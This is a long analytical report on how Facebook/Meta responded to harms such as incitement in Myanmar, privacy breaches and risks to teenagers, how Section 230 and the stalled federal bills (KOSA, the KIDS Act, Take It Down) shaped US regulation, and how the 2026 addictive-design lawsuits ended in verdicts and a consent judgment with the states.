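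In November 2018 Facebook admitted that before that year it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, reported that the company now had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers. Of the hate speech it acted on, Facebook had found 63 per cent before any user reported it, up from 13 per cent at the end of 2017. That percentage excludes hateful posts that Facebook did not act on, so it can rise while most of those posts stay up. The UN mission had wanted to know how much hate speech there was in Myanmar, but Facebook could not supply country-specific figures. The mission also did not determine how far the posts had led to violence, so nobody can say how many people a faster response would have saved.

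Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) gives some idea of how well the system works now. The group's monitors followed 232 Facebook posts that they judged serious enough for international law to permit or require restrictions. Within a month 57 per cent had disappeared, though some users may have deleted their own posts. The monitors reported the rest and appealed against every rejection, but 36 per cent of the original posts stayed up. They had found the posts through searches and referrals, so the result does not show how common such posts are.

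### Cambridge Analytica

Facebook was also dealing with a privacy scandal in the spring of 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had worked with an app developer to harvest personal information from millions of Facebook users. At the time, apps could collect data about their users' friends as well as the users themselves.

A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, barred Facebook from misleading people about how it shared their data. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop apps from collecting friends' data, but the FTC (2019) alleged that it went on sharing such data until at least June 2018. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue and the largest penalty for a privacy violation anywhere. It also accepted a 20-year order that requires a privacy review of every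 new product and an independent privacy committee on its board. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two.

### The leaked research on teenagers

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published findings from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had taken from the company. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. According to another presentation, 6 per cent of American and 13 per cent of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced those thoughts to Instagram.

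Both claims rested on small numbers. The one-in-three figure covered only girls who had already said they had body image problems, and only about 150 respondents answered the question, according to NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021). Of those girls, 22 per cent said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 per cent said it made no difference. The figures on suicidal thoughts came from a survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers, of whom 16 said such thoughts had started on Instagram. A third finding, that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression, came from focus groups with 40 young people whom the researchers had chosen because they were struggling.

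Facebook's head of research objected to how the newspaper had interpreted the slides. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021) pointed out that on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Facebook also said repeatedly in its notes on the slides that the research could not establish cause and effect.

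The objection that teenagers' opinions don't show what an app actually does to them is correct, but it applies equally to the 11 favourable results. Facebook was in a better position than anyone to test the effects with an experiment, yet the large one it ran in 2020 recruited adults rather than teenagers.

The company tried to act on what teenagers had told it. In November 2019 it introduced Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on a post from everyone but its author. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), the aims stated in internal documents were to relieve teenagers' anxiety about likes and to improve the company's reputation.

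### What improved

Meta now moderates content on a scale that would have been impossible with human reviewers alone. In 2025 the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta also estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91 per cent on Facebook, which means that roughly 9 in every 100 enforcement actions were mistakes. The two error rates are compatible because the first is a share of all posts, while the second is a share of only the posts Meta acted against.

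These regular reports are an improvement, and Human Rights Myanmar credits Meta with publishing more than most of its competitors. The reports still omit the country-level enforcement figures that the UN mission asked for in 2018.

After Myanmar and the foreign campaigns to influence elections, Meta also set up the Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews disputed moderation decisions and recommends policy changes. Carozza and Nossel (2025), both members of the Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that Meta deserves credit as the only social media company to accept meaningful outside oversight. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 per cent of them. That wording makes it hard to know how many have changed anything. One did lead Meta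 to give users more specific notices when it removes their posts after a formal report from a government.

In 2024 Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which put users under 18 on stricter settings by default. Most of the evidence about them comes from people with a stake in whether they work. In a poll commissioned by Meta, Ipsos (2025) found that 95 per cent of 1,000 American parents expected a new set of content settings to be helpful, but the poll didn't measure whether the settings helped. In Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), campaigners called Meta's safety measures "woefully ineffective". Meta points out that the share of American teenagers with major depression fell from 21 per cent in 2021 to 15 per cent in 2024, but Teen Accounts can't explain that fall because nearly all of it must have happened before they existed.

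### The reversals

In January 2025, as Donald Trump prepared to return to the White House, Zuckerberg announced a policy of more speech and fewer mistakes. Meta replaced its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. It limited much of its automatic moderation to illegal content and severe violations of its rules. It also began recommending political posts more widely, reversing a reduction it had started in 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol.

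Facebook removed 11.5 million posts for violence and incitement in the second half of 2024 and 1.4 million in the second half of 2025, according to figures Human Rights Myanmar drew from Meta's reports. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 per cent. This helps people whose posts it would have wrongly removed, but any company that removes much less will make fewer mistakes of this kind. Meta also says the share of harmful content stayed about the same in most categories.

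The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta reduced content moderation. Violent threats quadrupled, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). But the number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so threats rose much less as a share of comments.

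| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate per comment rose by roughly two-thirds, but harassment per comment did not rise. These counts are approximate because the language models that classified the comments were right only about 79 per cent of the time. A politician who receives four times as many threats may take little comfort from the smaller rise per comment. Meta's decision to promote more political posts probably contributed to the extra volume.

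Meta had also made such changes harder to study. In August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow how public posts spread, and offered a replacement only to approved researchers. In 2018 Warofka had named CrowdTangle as one way the company's partners would track harmful content in Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar tried to measure whether recommender systems were amplifying hatred there but gave up because the platforms shared too little data.

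### Whether reputation and advertisers are enough

Platforms need users to keep coming back and advertisers to keep paying, so they have a reason to deal with harm before any law requires it. This sometimes led them to act. Under public criticism, Facebook hired reviewers for Myanmar and created the Oversight Board. Ynetnews lists threats of advertiser boycotts and pressure from regulators among the reasons platforms built automatic moderation.

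But Facebook responded to publicity much faster than to warnings. Callan and the activists who followed warned it about Myanmar for more than four years, and most of the reviewers arrived in the months after the UN criticised it publicly. The commercial damage was small. Facebook's revenue, nearly all of it from advertising, rose from $55.8 billion in 2018 to $86 billion in 2020, despite Myanmar, Cambridge Analytica and the FTC's record penalty.

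How a company protects its reputation also depends on whose good opinion it needs most. Human rights groups wanted Facebook to remove more content. Republican leaders, who met its executives in June 2018 to complain about the new ranking, suspected it of suppressing conservatives. In 2025 Meta moved towards the Republicans' position and abandoned fact-checking, which no law had required. By contrast, Meta can't drop the privacy reviews that the FTC imposed in 2019 without the consent of the agency or a court. Concern for its reputation led Facebook to start several corrections but gave it no lasting reason to keep them.

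### The dates for Facebook's response

The 2013 warnings about Myanmar and the staff's doubts about the angry emoji were private, so we measure the platforms' response time from a later date in both cases. For teenagers, we measure it from Twenge's 2017 article.

| Harm | First public warning | Binding rule | Change in the product | Measured fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking that rewards anger | Early 2019 | No US federal rule | September 2020, when the angry emoji lost its weight | 2020, for misinformation and graphic violence, in company data |
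| Incitement in Myanmar | July 2014 at the latest | None | 2018 | Unknown, for lack of country data |
| Apps' access to friends' data | 2012 at the latest | 2012, strengthened in 2019 | June 2018 at the earliest | Not established |
| Harm to teenagers on Instagram | 2017 | No US federal rule | 2024, with Teen Accounts | Not established |

The platforms took from about a year and a half, for the angry emoji, to seven years, for teenagers, to change their products. A child who was 11 when Twenge's article appeared was turning 18, too old for a Teen Account, in the year Instagram introduced them. In Myanmar, the change came about four years after the public warning and several months after most of the refugees had fled.

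## Section 230 and the stalled federal law in the United States

Facebook changed its ranking and its teenagers' accounts though no federal law required it to, and Congress still had not passed such a law by December 2026. Lawsuits by users who believed a platform had harmed them might also have forced changes, but Section 230, a 1996 statute, ended most of these cases before they reached a jury. States passed their own laws imposing new duties on platforms, but judges blocked many of them on First Amendment free-speech grounds.

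### What Section 230 protects

In the early 1990s, American online services took on more legal risk if they moderated what users posted. A federal judge ruled in 1991 that CompuServe, which did not review what it carried, was like a bookshop and could not be held liable for defamation it knew nothing about. In 1995 a New York judge treated Prodigy, which removed offensive posts from its message boards, as a publisher liable for whatever its users wrote.

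Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, thought this punished companies for trying to keep their services decent. They wrote what became Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Under its main clause, nobody may treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. Another clause protects services that remove material in good faith. The protection does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property, or material the company helped create.

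The statute did not specify what happens when a company knows about a harmful post and leaves it up. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts that mocked the victims and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man with no connection to the advertisement. Zeran soon received an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL took down the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared, and he sued the company for acting too slowly. His lawyers argued that Congress had protected services only as publishers, and that AOL should be liable for defamatory posts it knew about, just as a bookseller can be liable for selling a book they know is libellous.

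In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected this argument. The judges classed a distributor as a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected both. They also reasoned that if a complaint were enough to make a service liable, a service with millions of posts would delete whatever anyone complained about. That fear was reasonable, but the ruling gave a company that ignored a warning the same protection as one that never received one.

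Courts across the country followed *Zeran*. In 2019 another appeals court extended Section 230's protection to recommendations in *Force v. Facebook*, a suit by victims of Hamas attacks, reasoning that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. Congress has made one large exception to that protection, in a 2018 law on sex trafficking that also created a new criminal offence. Three years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had used the offence only once.

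### Whose speech is a recommendation?

Suppose a platform's software shows a child a dangerous video made by a stranger. If the harm comes from the stranger's speech, Section 230 bars a lawsuit. If the choice to show the video is the platform's own speech, Section 230 doesn't apply, because it covers only information from someone else, but the company can claim First Amendment protection. If the choice is a product feature, like a car's brakes, the company may have neither defence. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits over addictive design have relied mainly on this last argument.

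The US Supreme Court considered the question in 2023 but declined to decide it. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos to likely sympathisers. The companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, concerned a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The issue was whether platforms that knew Islamic State was using them had aided and abetted its violence.

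The justices unanimously ruled for the companies in *Taamneh*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in a wrong, and that the platforms had only failed to remove a group that used services open to everyone. He regarded their ranking software as passive because it matched Islamic State's videos to interested users just as it matched any other video. The claims in *Gonzalez* rested on much the same theory, so the Court sent that case back in a three-page opinion without interpreting Section 230.

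A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the justices described a feed very differently. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 restricting large platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts, largely because Republicans believed the companies were suppressing conservatives. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company that selects and orders other people's posts under its own standards produces expression, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

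The Court still returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not examined how the laws would apply to other services, such as private messaging. It also left open how far the Constitution protects feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Most complaints about ranked feeds concern this kind of engagement-based ranking. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, doubted that software expresses anything when it simply delivers what it predicts a user will like.

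In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, relied on *Moody* to limit platforms' protection under Section 230. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died after copying a "blackout challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's software had put the video in her feed. The court reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, it can't also be information provided by someone else. Section 230 therefore did not protect the recommendation, though the judges suggested that it might have applied if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

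Other judges disagreed. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in a Charleston church argued that Facebook's ranking had radicalised the killer. The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, held that sorting posts is what publishers do and that Section 230 therefore protected Meta. Later that year, a New York appeals court voted three to two to reject claims arising from a racist massacre in Buffalo. The majority added that even if the feeds were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them. The dissenters thought the families were suing over a dangerous product. Nearly thirty years after Congress passed Section 230, a platform's legal risk from recommending a video depended on where the lawsuit was filed.

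### What the states could require

Changing Section 230 would let more people sue platforms, but it would not settle what a legislature may order them to do. When a law restricts speech because of its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws survive that test. Intermediate scrutiny requires only an important purpose and a reasonably close fit between that purpose and the restriction. Minors have speech rights too, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

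NetChoice sued over one state youth-safety law after another. The results depended heavily on what each law required and which court heard the case.

| State law | Main requirement | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 2023 | Parental consent for minors' accounts | A district judge struck it down in March 2025 |
| Mississippi, 2024 | Age checks, and parental consent for minors | The Supreme Court let the state enforce it in August 2025 while the case continued |
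| Florida, 2024 | No accounts under 14 on platforms with addictive features | A judge blocked it in June 2025; an appeals court lifted the block that November |
| California, 2024 | Parental consent before minors get personalised feeds | An appeals court mostly refused to block it in September 2025 |

In the Mississippi case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that NetChoice had not shown enough harm to justify emergency relief. Mississippi could therefore enforce the law. In the California case, the judges considered a question that *Moody* had left open, whether a personalised feed is expression. They said the answer depends on how each company's software works, so a trade association could not win the point for all its members at once. However, they blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

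An earlier California law was closer to the federal proposals. It required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. In 2024 the same appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made private companies judge which lawful speech was harmful to children.

States had more success with pornography. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that states may already keep such material from children and that the burden on adults who must prove their age is incidental, so intermediate scrutiny was enough. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdens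 speech that adults have a right to see. The ruling makes age assurance easier to defend in general, but states can't use the same argument to restrict access to most social media posts, which are lawful for children to read.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, five months after the leak of Facebook's research on teenagers. Its central provision is a duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users under 17. Platforms would also have to give minors protective settings by default, curb features that prolong scrolling and respond to reports of harm, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*.

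A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2023. Axios' *Senate Commerce Committee advances KOSA and COPPA* (2023) reported that several members already wanted changes because gay and transgender groups feared the bill would damage online communities. In early 2024 the sponsors narrowed the duty of care and left its enforcement to the FTC, so that state attorneys general could not use it against material they disliked. Several national LGBTQ organisations then dropped their opposition. The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, with Senator Wyden, the co-author of Section 230, among those voting against it.

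House leaders let the kids' online safety bill die. Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted to be sure that a duty of care would not "open the door for violations of free speech", according to The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill in May 2025.

The House passed its own version, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, under a fast procedure that needed two-thirds of those voting, or 256. The bill combines a weaker KOSA with other bills. It would require "reasonable policies" against harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales, rather than impose a duty of care, as Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) explained. The Senate bill also covers eating disorders, depression and anxiety. Threats and drug sales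 are mostly illegal already, whereas a post that makes one teenager anxious may be lawful and may comfort another. Under the Senate bill, a company would also have to decide which of its features foreseeably cause depression, a question researchers have not settled.

The two chambers moved closer on other points. The House had wanted the federal standard to override state laws, but a late compromise allowed states to pass stricter ones. The House had also long wanted platforms to owe duties only to users they actually knew were minors, but it now accepted that those duties should extend to users they ought to know are minors. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned in Roll Call that this change would push companies to collect identity documents or scan faces, even though the bill doesn't require age checks.

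Blackburn and Blumenthal rejected the House bill the day it passed. Senator Maria Cantwell said its remaining pre-emption language would have prevented the recent California lawsuits against social media companies, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, said he had written it to preserve stronger state laws, including any with a duty of care.

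On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, including its duty of care, by voice vote. The bill then had 75 cosponsors, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. By early December 2026, the KIDS Act had passed only the House, and the new KOSA had cleared only its committee. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

Senators by then hoped to pass a narrower measure, which they had attached to the Senate's annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. KOSA's supporters may have better prospects in the new Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy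 Roundup*). The House leaders who opposed the duty of care will lose control of the agenda, but supporters will have to introduce a new bill, which will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The narrow law that passed

Congress showed in 2025 that it could act on a smaller problem. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, after teenage girls described how classmates had made fake nudes of them. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The removal requirement took effect a year later.

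For this one kind of material, Congress adopted a version of the rule that Zeran asked for, in which a service must act once it receives a complaint. The objection from *Zeran* applies here too. Civil-liberties groups warned that companies with 48 hours to decide would remove lawful images in response to bad-faith complaints, and the Act gives the person who posted an image no right of appeal. The FTC enforces the removal duty, so victims can't use it to sue a platform. A further bill would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Mollenkamp reported that it had passed the Senate in January 2026 but that the House had not taken it up.

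The Act had advantages that KOSA lacks. It covers a recognisable kind of image, the victim identifies it, and few people defend a right to publish it. A platform can comply without having to judge what harms teenagers' mental health.

### Why Congress did not agree

Many of KOSA's supporters blame lobbying. Meta alone reported spending more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* (2026) accuses the company of trying to rewrite the bill to end lawsuits. Lenhart's *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (2026) points out that committees have little more than half the staff they had in the early 1990s, and that lobbyists often shape or even write legislation.

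Ninety-one senators voted for KOSA despite the industry's spending, and companies including Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed it. But opponents can block a bill by persuading only the leaders of one chamber, who decide what comes to a vote. Lobbying could therefore have blocked KOSA without changing any recorded votes, but the public evidence can't show whether it did.

Partisan disagreement about speech better explains why Congress has not rewritten Section 230. In 2020 both Joe Biden and Donald Trump wanted to repeal it, Biden because platforms left falsehoods up and Trump because he thought they silenced conservatives. Addressing one complaint would have made the other worse. KOSA divides the parties much less. Both it and the House compromise had sponsors from each party, and the main dispute over the duty of care is between the House and the Senate.

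The constitutional objection is stronger than it looked in 2022, because courts have since blocked state laws with similar aims. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told The Record that House leaders were willing to defy public anger at technology companies, which showed how extreme the duty of care was. But fear of the courts can't fully explain why federal legislation has stalled, because Congress has also failed to pass a bill that raises fewer speech problems. COPPA 2.0, which would extend children's existing privacy protections to teenagers under 17, passed the Senate unanimously in March 2026 and then stalled in the House, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026).

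Some objections came from people with no evident interest in protecting the companies. Senator Ed Markey, the Democratic sponsor of COPPA 2.0, fears that officials could use KOSA against LGBTQ young people, especially under an FTC that he accuses of targeting transgender children (*Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026). The FTC would help decide what counts as reasonable care, and its leadership changes with the president. KOSA's sponsors answer that the duty concerns product design. In a ranked feed, design is hard to separate from content, since a platform told to prevent anxiety could comply most easily by showing less material about any contested subject. These objections improved the bill in 2024 but lost it few votes in the Senate.

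In 2026 the White House complicated matters by offering to support online safety measures in return for a law overriding state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). By 21 July the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*).

The immediate cause of the stalemate is that each chamber has preferred passing no law to passing the other's version. House leaders would not accept a duty of care, and Blackburn called a bill without one "toothless". Constitutional doubts and civil-liberties objections gave the House respectable reasons to hold out, and companies that wanted no duty of care benefited from every year of delay. The delay had some value, since the present KOSA addresses more of its critics' objections than the 2022 text did, but in the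 meantime the bill gave minors no federal protection.

### The dates for American legislation

For harm to teenagers, the delay again starts with Twenge's 2017 article. For intimate images, it starts no later than 2014, when the law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks published *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*.

| Harm and level of government | First public warning | Binding rule | Change in the product | Measured fall in harm |
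|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to teenagers, federal | 2017 | None by December 2026 | None required by Congress | Not established |
| Harm to teenagers, states | 2017 | From 2023, though courts blocked many laws | Varies by state | Not established |
| Intimate images, federal | 2014 at the latest | May 2025, with removal duties from May 2026 | Voluntary bans from 2015; 48-hour removal due from May 2026 | Not established |

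Congress has gone nine years without passing a general rule for teenagers on social media. The Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images posted without consent, took 11 months from introduction to signature, but it came about 11 years after Citron and Franks's warning and a decade after Reddit and Twitter banned such images.

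## The American lawsuits over addictive design

While Congress argued over a new duty of care, lawyers for families, school districts and states relied on older law. A business can be liable for carelessly injuring its products' users, and consumer-protection statutes forbid it to mislead the public about safety. From 2022, plaintiffs brought thousands of such claims against Meta, TikTok, Google (which owns YouTube) and Snap (which runs the messaging app Snapchat). The claims targeted addictive design, plaintiffs' and regulators' term for features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, which they say drive compulsive use. In 2026 the lawsuits produced the first jury verdicts against the companies. They also led Meta to accept court-enforced limits on teenagers' time on Facebook and Instagram and to promise states up to $17.1 billion.

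### Blaming the feature instead of the post

Section 230 bars most claims against social media companies over what users post, so a plaintiff has to trace the injury to something the company did itself. If a teenager watches football clips, and autoplay and late notifications keep her awake until three in the morning for months, her lawyer can argue that the lost sleep caused her depression and that the subject of the clips made no difference. But if she became depressed after weeks of watching videos about self-harm, her lawyer can hardly explain the injury without mentioning those videos, which other users made.

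Most cases involve both design and content. The companies argue that an endless feed of dull posts wouldn't hook anyone, so a complaint about a feature is really a complaint about the posts it delivers. Judges have accepted part of this argument. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits in Oakland, California, ruled in November 2023 that Section 230 barred design claims over endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, but not over weak age checks or parental controls. She also allowed plaintiffs to argue that the companies should have warned users about the risks. In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the lawsuits in California's state courts, let claims of careless design go ahead.

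Under traditional product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care, for example when the product's dangers outweigh its benefits and a safer design was available. Judge Kuhl thought this law did not fit apps because they are not physical objects, so the plaintiffs had to prove negligence, meaning that the companies took less care than a reasonable company would have. The most damaging evidence is that a company's own staff proposed a safer version of a feature and its executives rejected it.

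A plaintiff can also claim that the company failed to warn her. She must then show that it knew, or should have known, about a danger that ordinary users would not recognise. *Judge Continues Bellwether 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, Social Media Platforms* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes the allegation that the companies "had a duty to disclose dangerous and defective features". Leaked research is especially useful for this claim because, although Facebook's surveys of teenagers could not establish cause and effect, they can help show what the company had reason to worry about.

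Causation is harder to prove. The plaintiff must persuade a jury both that a platform can cause an illness like hers and that it did so in her case. The experiments on social media and mood mostly concern the first point. A jury can't infer from an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations whether one particular girl would have become depressed anyway. But California only requires the company's carelessness to be a "substantial factor" in her illness, so a plaintiff who also had a difficult childhood can still win.

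State attorneys general have an easier task when they sue for deception. They need to show that a company's statements about safety were likely to mislead people, but they can win penalties without proving that the app made any particular teenager ill.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In October 2022 a panel of federal judges sent the early cases to Gonzalez Rogers as a multidistrict litigation, which puts many similar federal lawsuits before one judge. California's courts gathered their own cases under Kuhl. By January 2026 Kuhl's proceeding involved more than 1,600 plaintiffs, including over 350 families and 250 school districts, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Landmark 2026 Social Media Cases* (2026). No court could try so many cases one at a time, so both judges scheduled bellwether trials, test trials of one or a few cases that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

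In November 2025 Judge Kuhl rejected the companies' last attempt to avoid a jury (Claims Journal, *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2025). The first plaintiff was K.G.M., a young woman from Chico, California, who said she had begun watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. Snap settled with her before the trial. TikTok settled just before jury selection on 27 January, leaving only Meta and YouTube as defendants (SiliconANGLE, *Social media giants head to court in landmark addiction trial*, 2026).

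Meta blamed K.G.M.'s troubled home life for her problems. Google said YouTube was a streaming service, not social media. On 25 March the jury found both companies liable and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. In June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). A higher court could still decide that Section 230 or the First Amendment should have kept the case from the jury.

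Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, or $6 million roughly every 16 minutes. The danger to the company was the number of plaintiffs waiting behind K.G.M. A thousand similar awards would total $6 billion, or $1.5 billion if plaintiffs won only one case in four. A single trial is a poor guide to those odds, since the next jury might dislike the plaintiff or believe a different expert.

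The companies have since avoided giving juries many chances to improve the estimate. Jury selection in a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October. The two plaintiffs complained of endless scrolling and of Snapstreaks, Snapchat's count of the consecutive days two friends have messaged each other, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. Two days later Meta settled with the plaintiff who was suing it, an 18-year-old from Mississippi. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reported that the case against Snap went on. Settling is often sensible for both sides, but the public then learns less about whether the claims are true.

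### New Mexico and the schools

New Mexico sued Meta alone in 2023, after state investigators opened accounts in the names of invented children and received sexual messages. The state accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were. On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury imposed $375 million in penalties. State law allows up to $5,000 for each violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations.

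The state also claimed that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as a clean river or public health. The usual remedy is to make the defendant pay for the clean-up. In August the court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce the harm to young people. Unlike the verdict, which penalised Meta for what it had done, the fund is meant to help those still affected.

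School districts claimed nuisance as well as negligence. They said that compulsive use had left their pupils distressed and distracted, and they wanted the companies to cover the cost, as *Public Schools and Social Media Addiction* (Calvert, 2026) explains. This adds a step to the causal argument, because a district has to show both that the platforms harmed its pupils and that the harm made the district spend extra money. In February 2026 Gonzalez Rogers decided that a jury could hear this argument from the schools of Breathitt County, in rural Kentucky. More than 1,000 other districts had filed similar claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026).

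By late May all four companies had settled Breathitt's case before a jury could hear it, and the other districts were still waiting for a trial, according to the Daily Journal's *States' social media addiction case against Meta set for Oakland trial* (2026). The settlements are encouraging for those districts but leave open whether a jury would accept the longer chain of causes.

### How Meta came to settle with the states

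The states had been working on their case for five years. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general urged Facebook to drop its plans for an Instagram for children under 13. That November, two months after the company's research leaked, a bipartisan group of attorneys general opened an investigation, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and others sued in their own courts. The states accused the company of designing features that encouraged excessive use, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13.

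The federal trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026 with four of the states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* described it as a potential trillion-dollar case. The sums could be that large because state laws set penalties for each violation. California allows up to $2,500 per violation, so a court that found one violation for each of a million minors could impose $2.5 billion in that state alone, and far more if it found several per minor. Judges have discretion over the total, and a trillion-dollar award was never likely, but Meta still had a strong reason to avoid having a jury count violations.

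On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement is a consent judgment, a settlement entered as a court order, so a court can punish Meta for breaking it. The same day, Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers and approved the part before her, which covered 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The remaining states needed approval from their own courts.

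Texas made a separate deal on the same day for more than $1 billion, with similar limits on time and notifications, according to ComplexDiscovery. New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and Florida's attorney general dismissed the other states' money as "peanuts".

### What the consent judgment requires

The main restrictions have two versions. Meta must apply the milder one now, and the stricter one if its competitors accept equivalent obligations.

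| Term | What applies now | What applies if rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users under 18 | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments to the states over ten years | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

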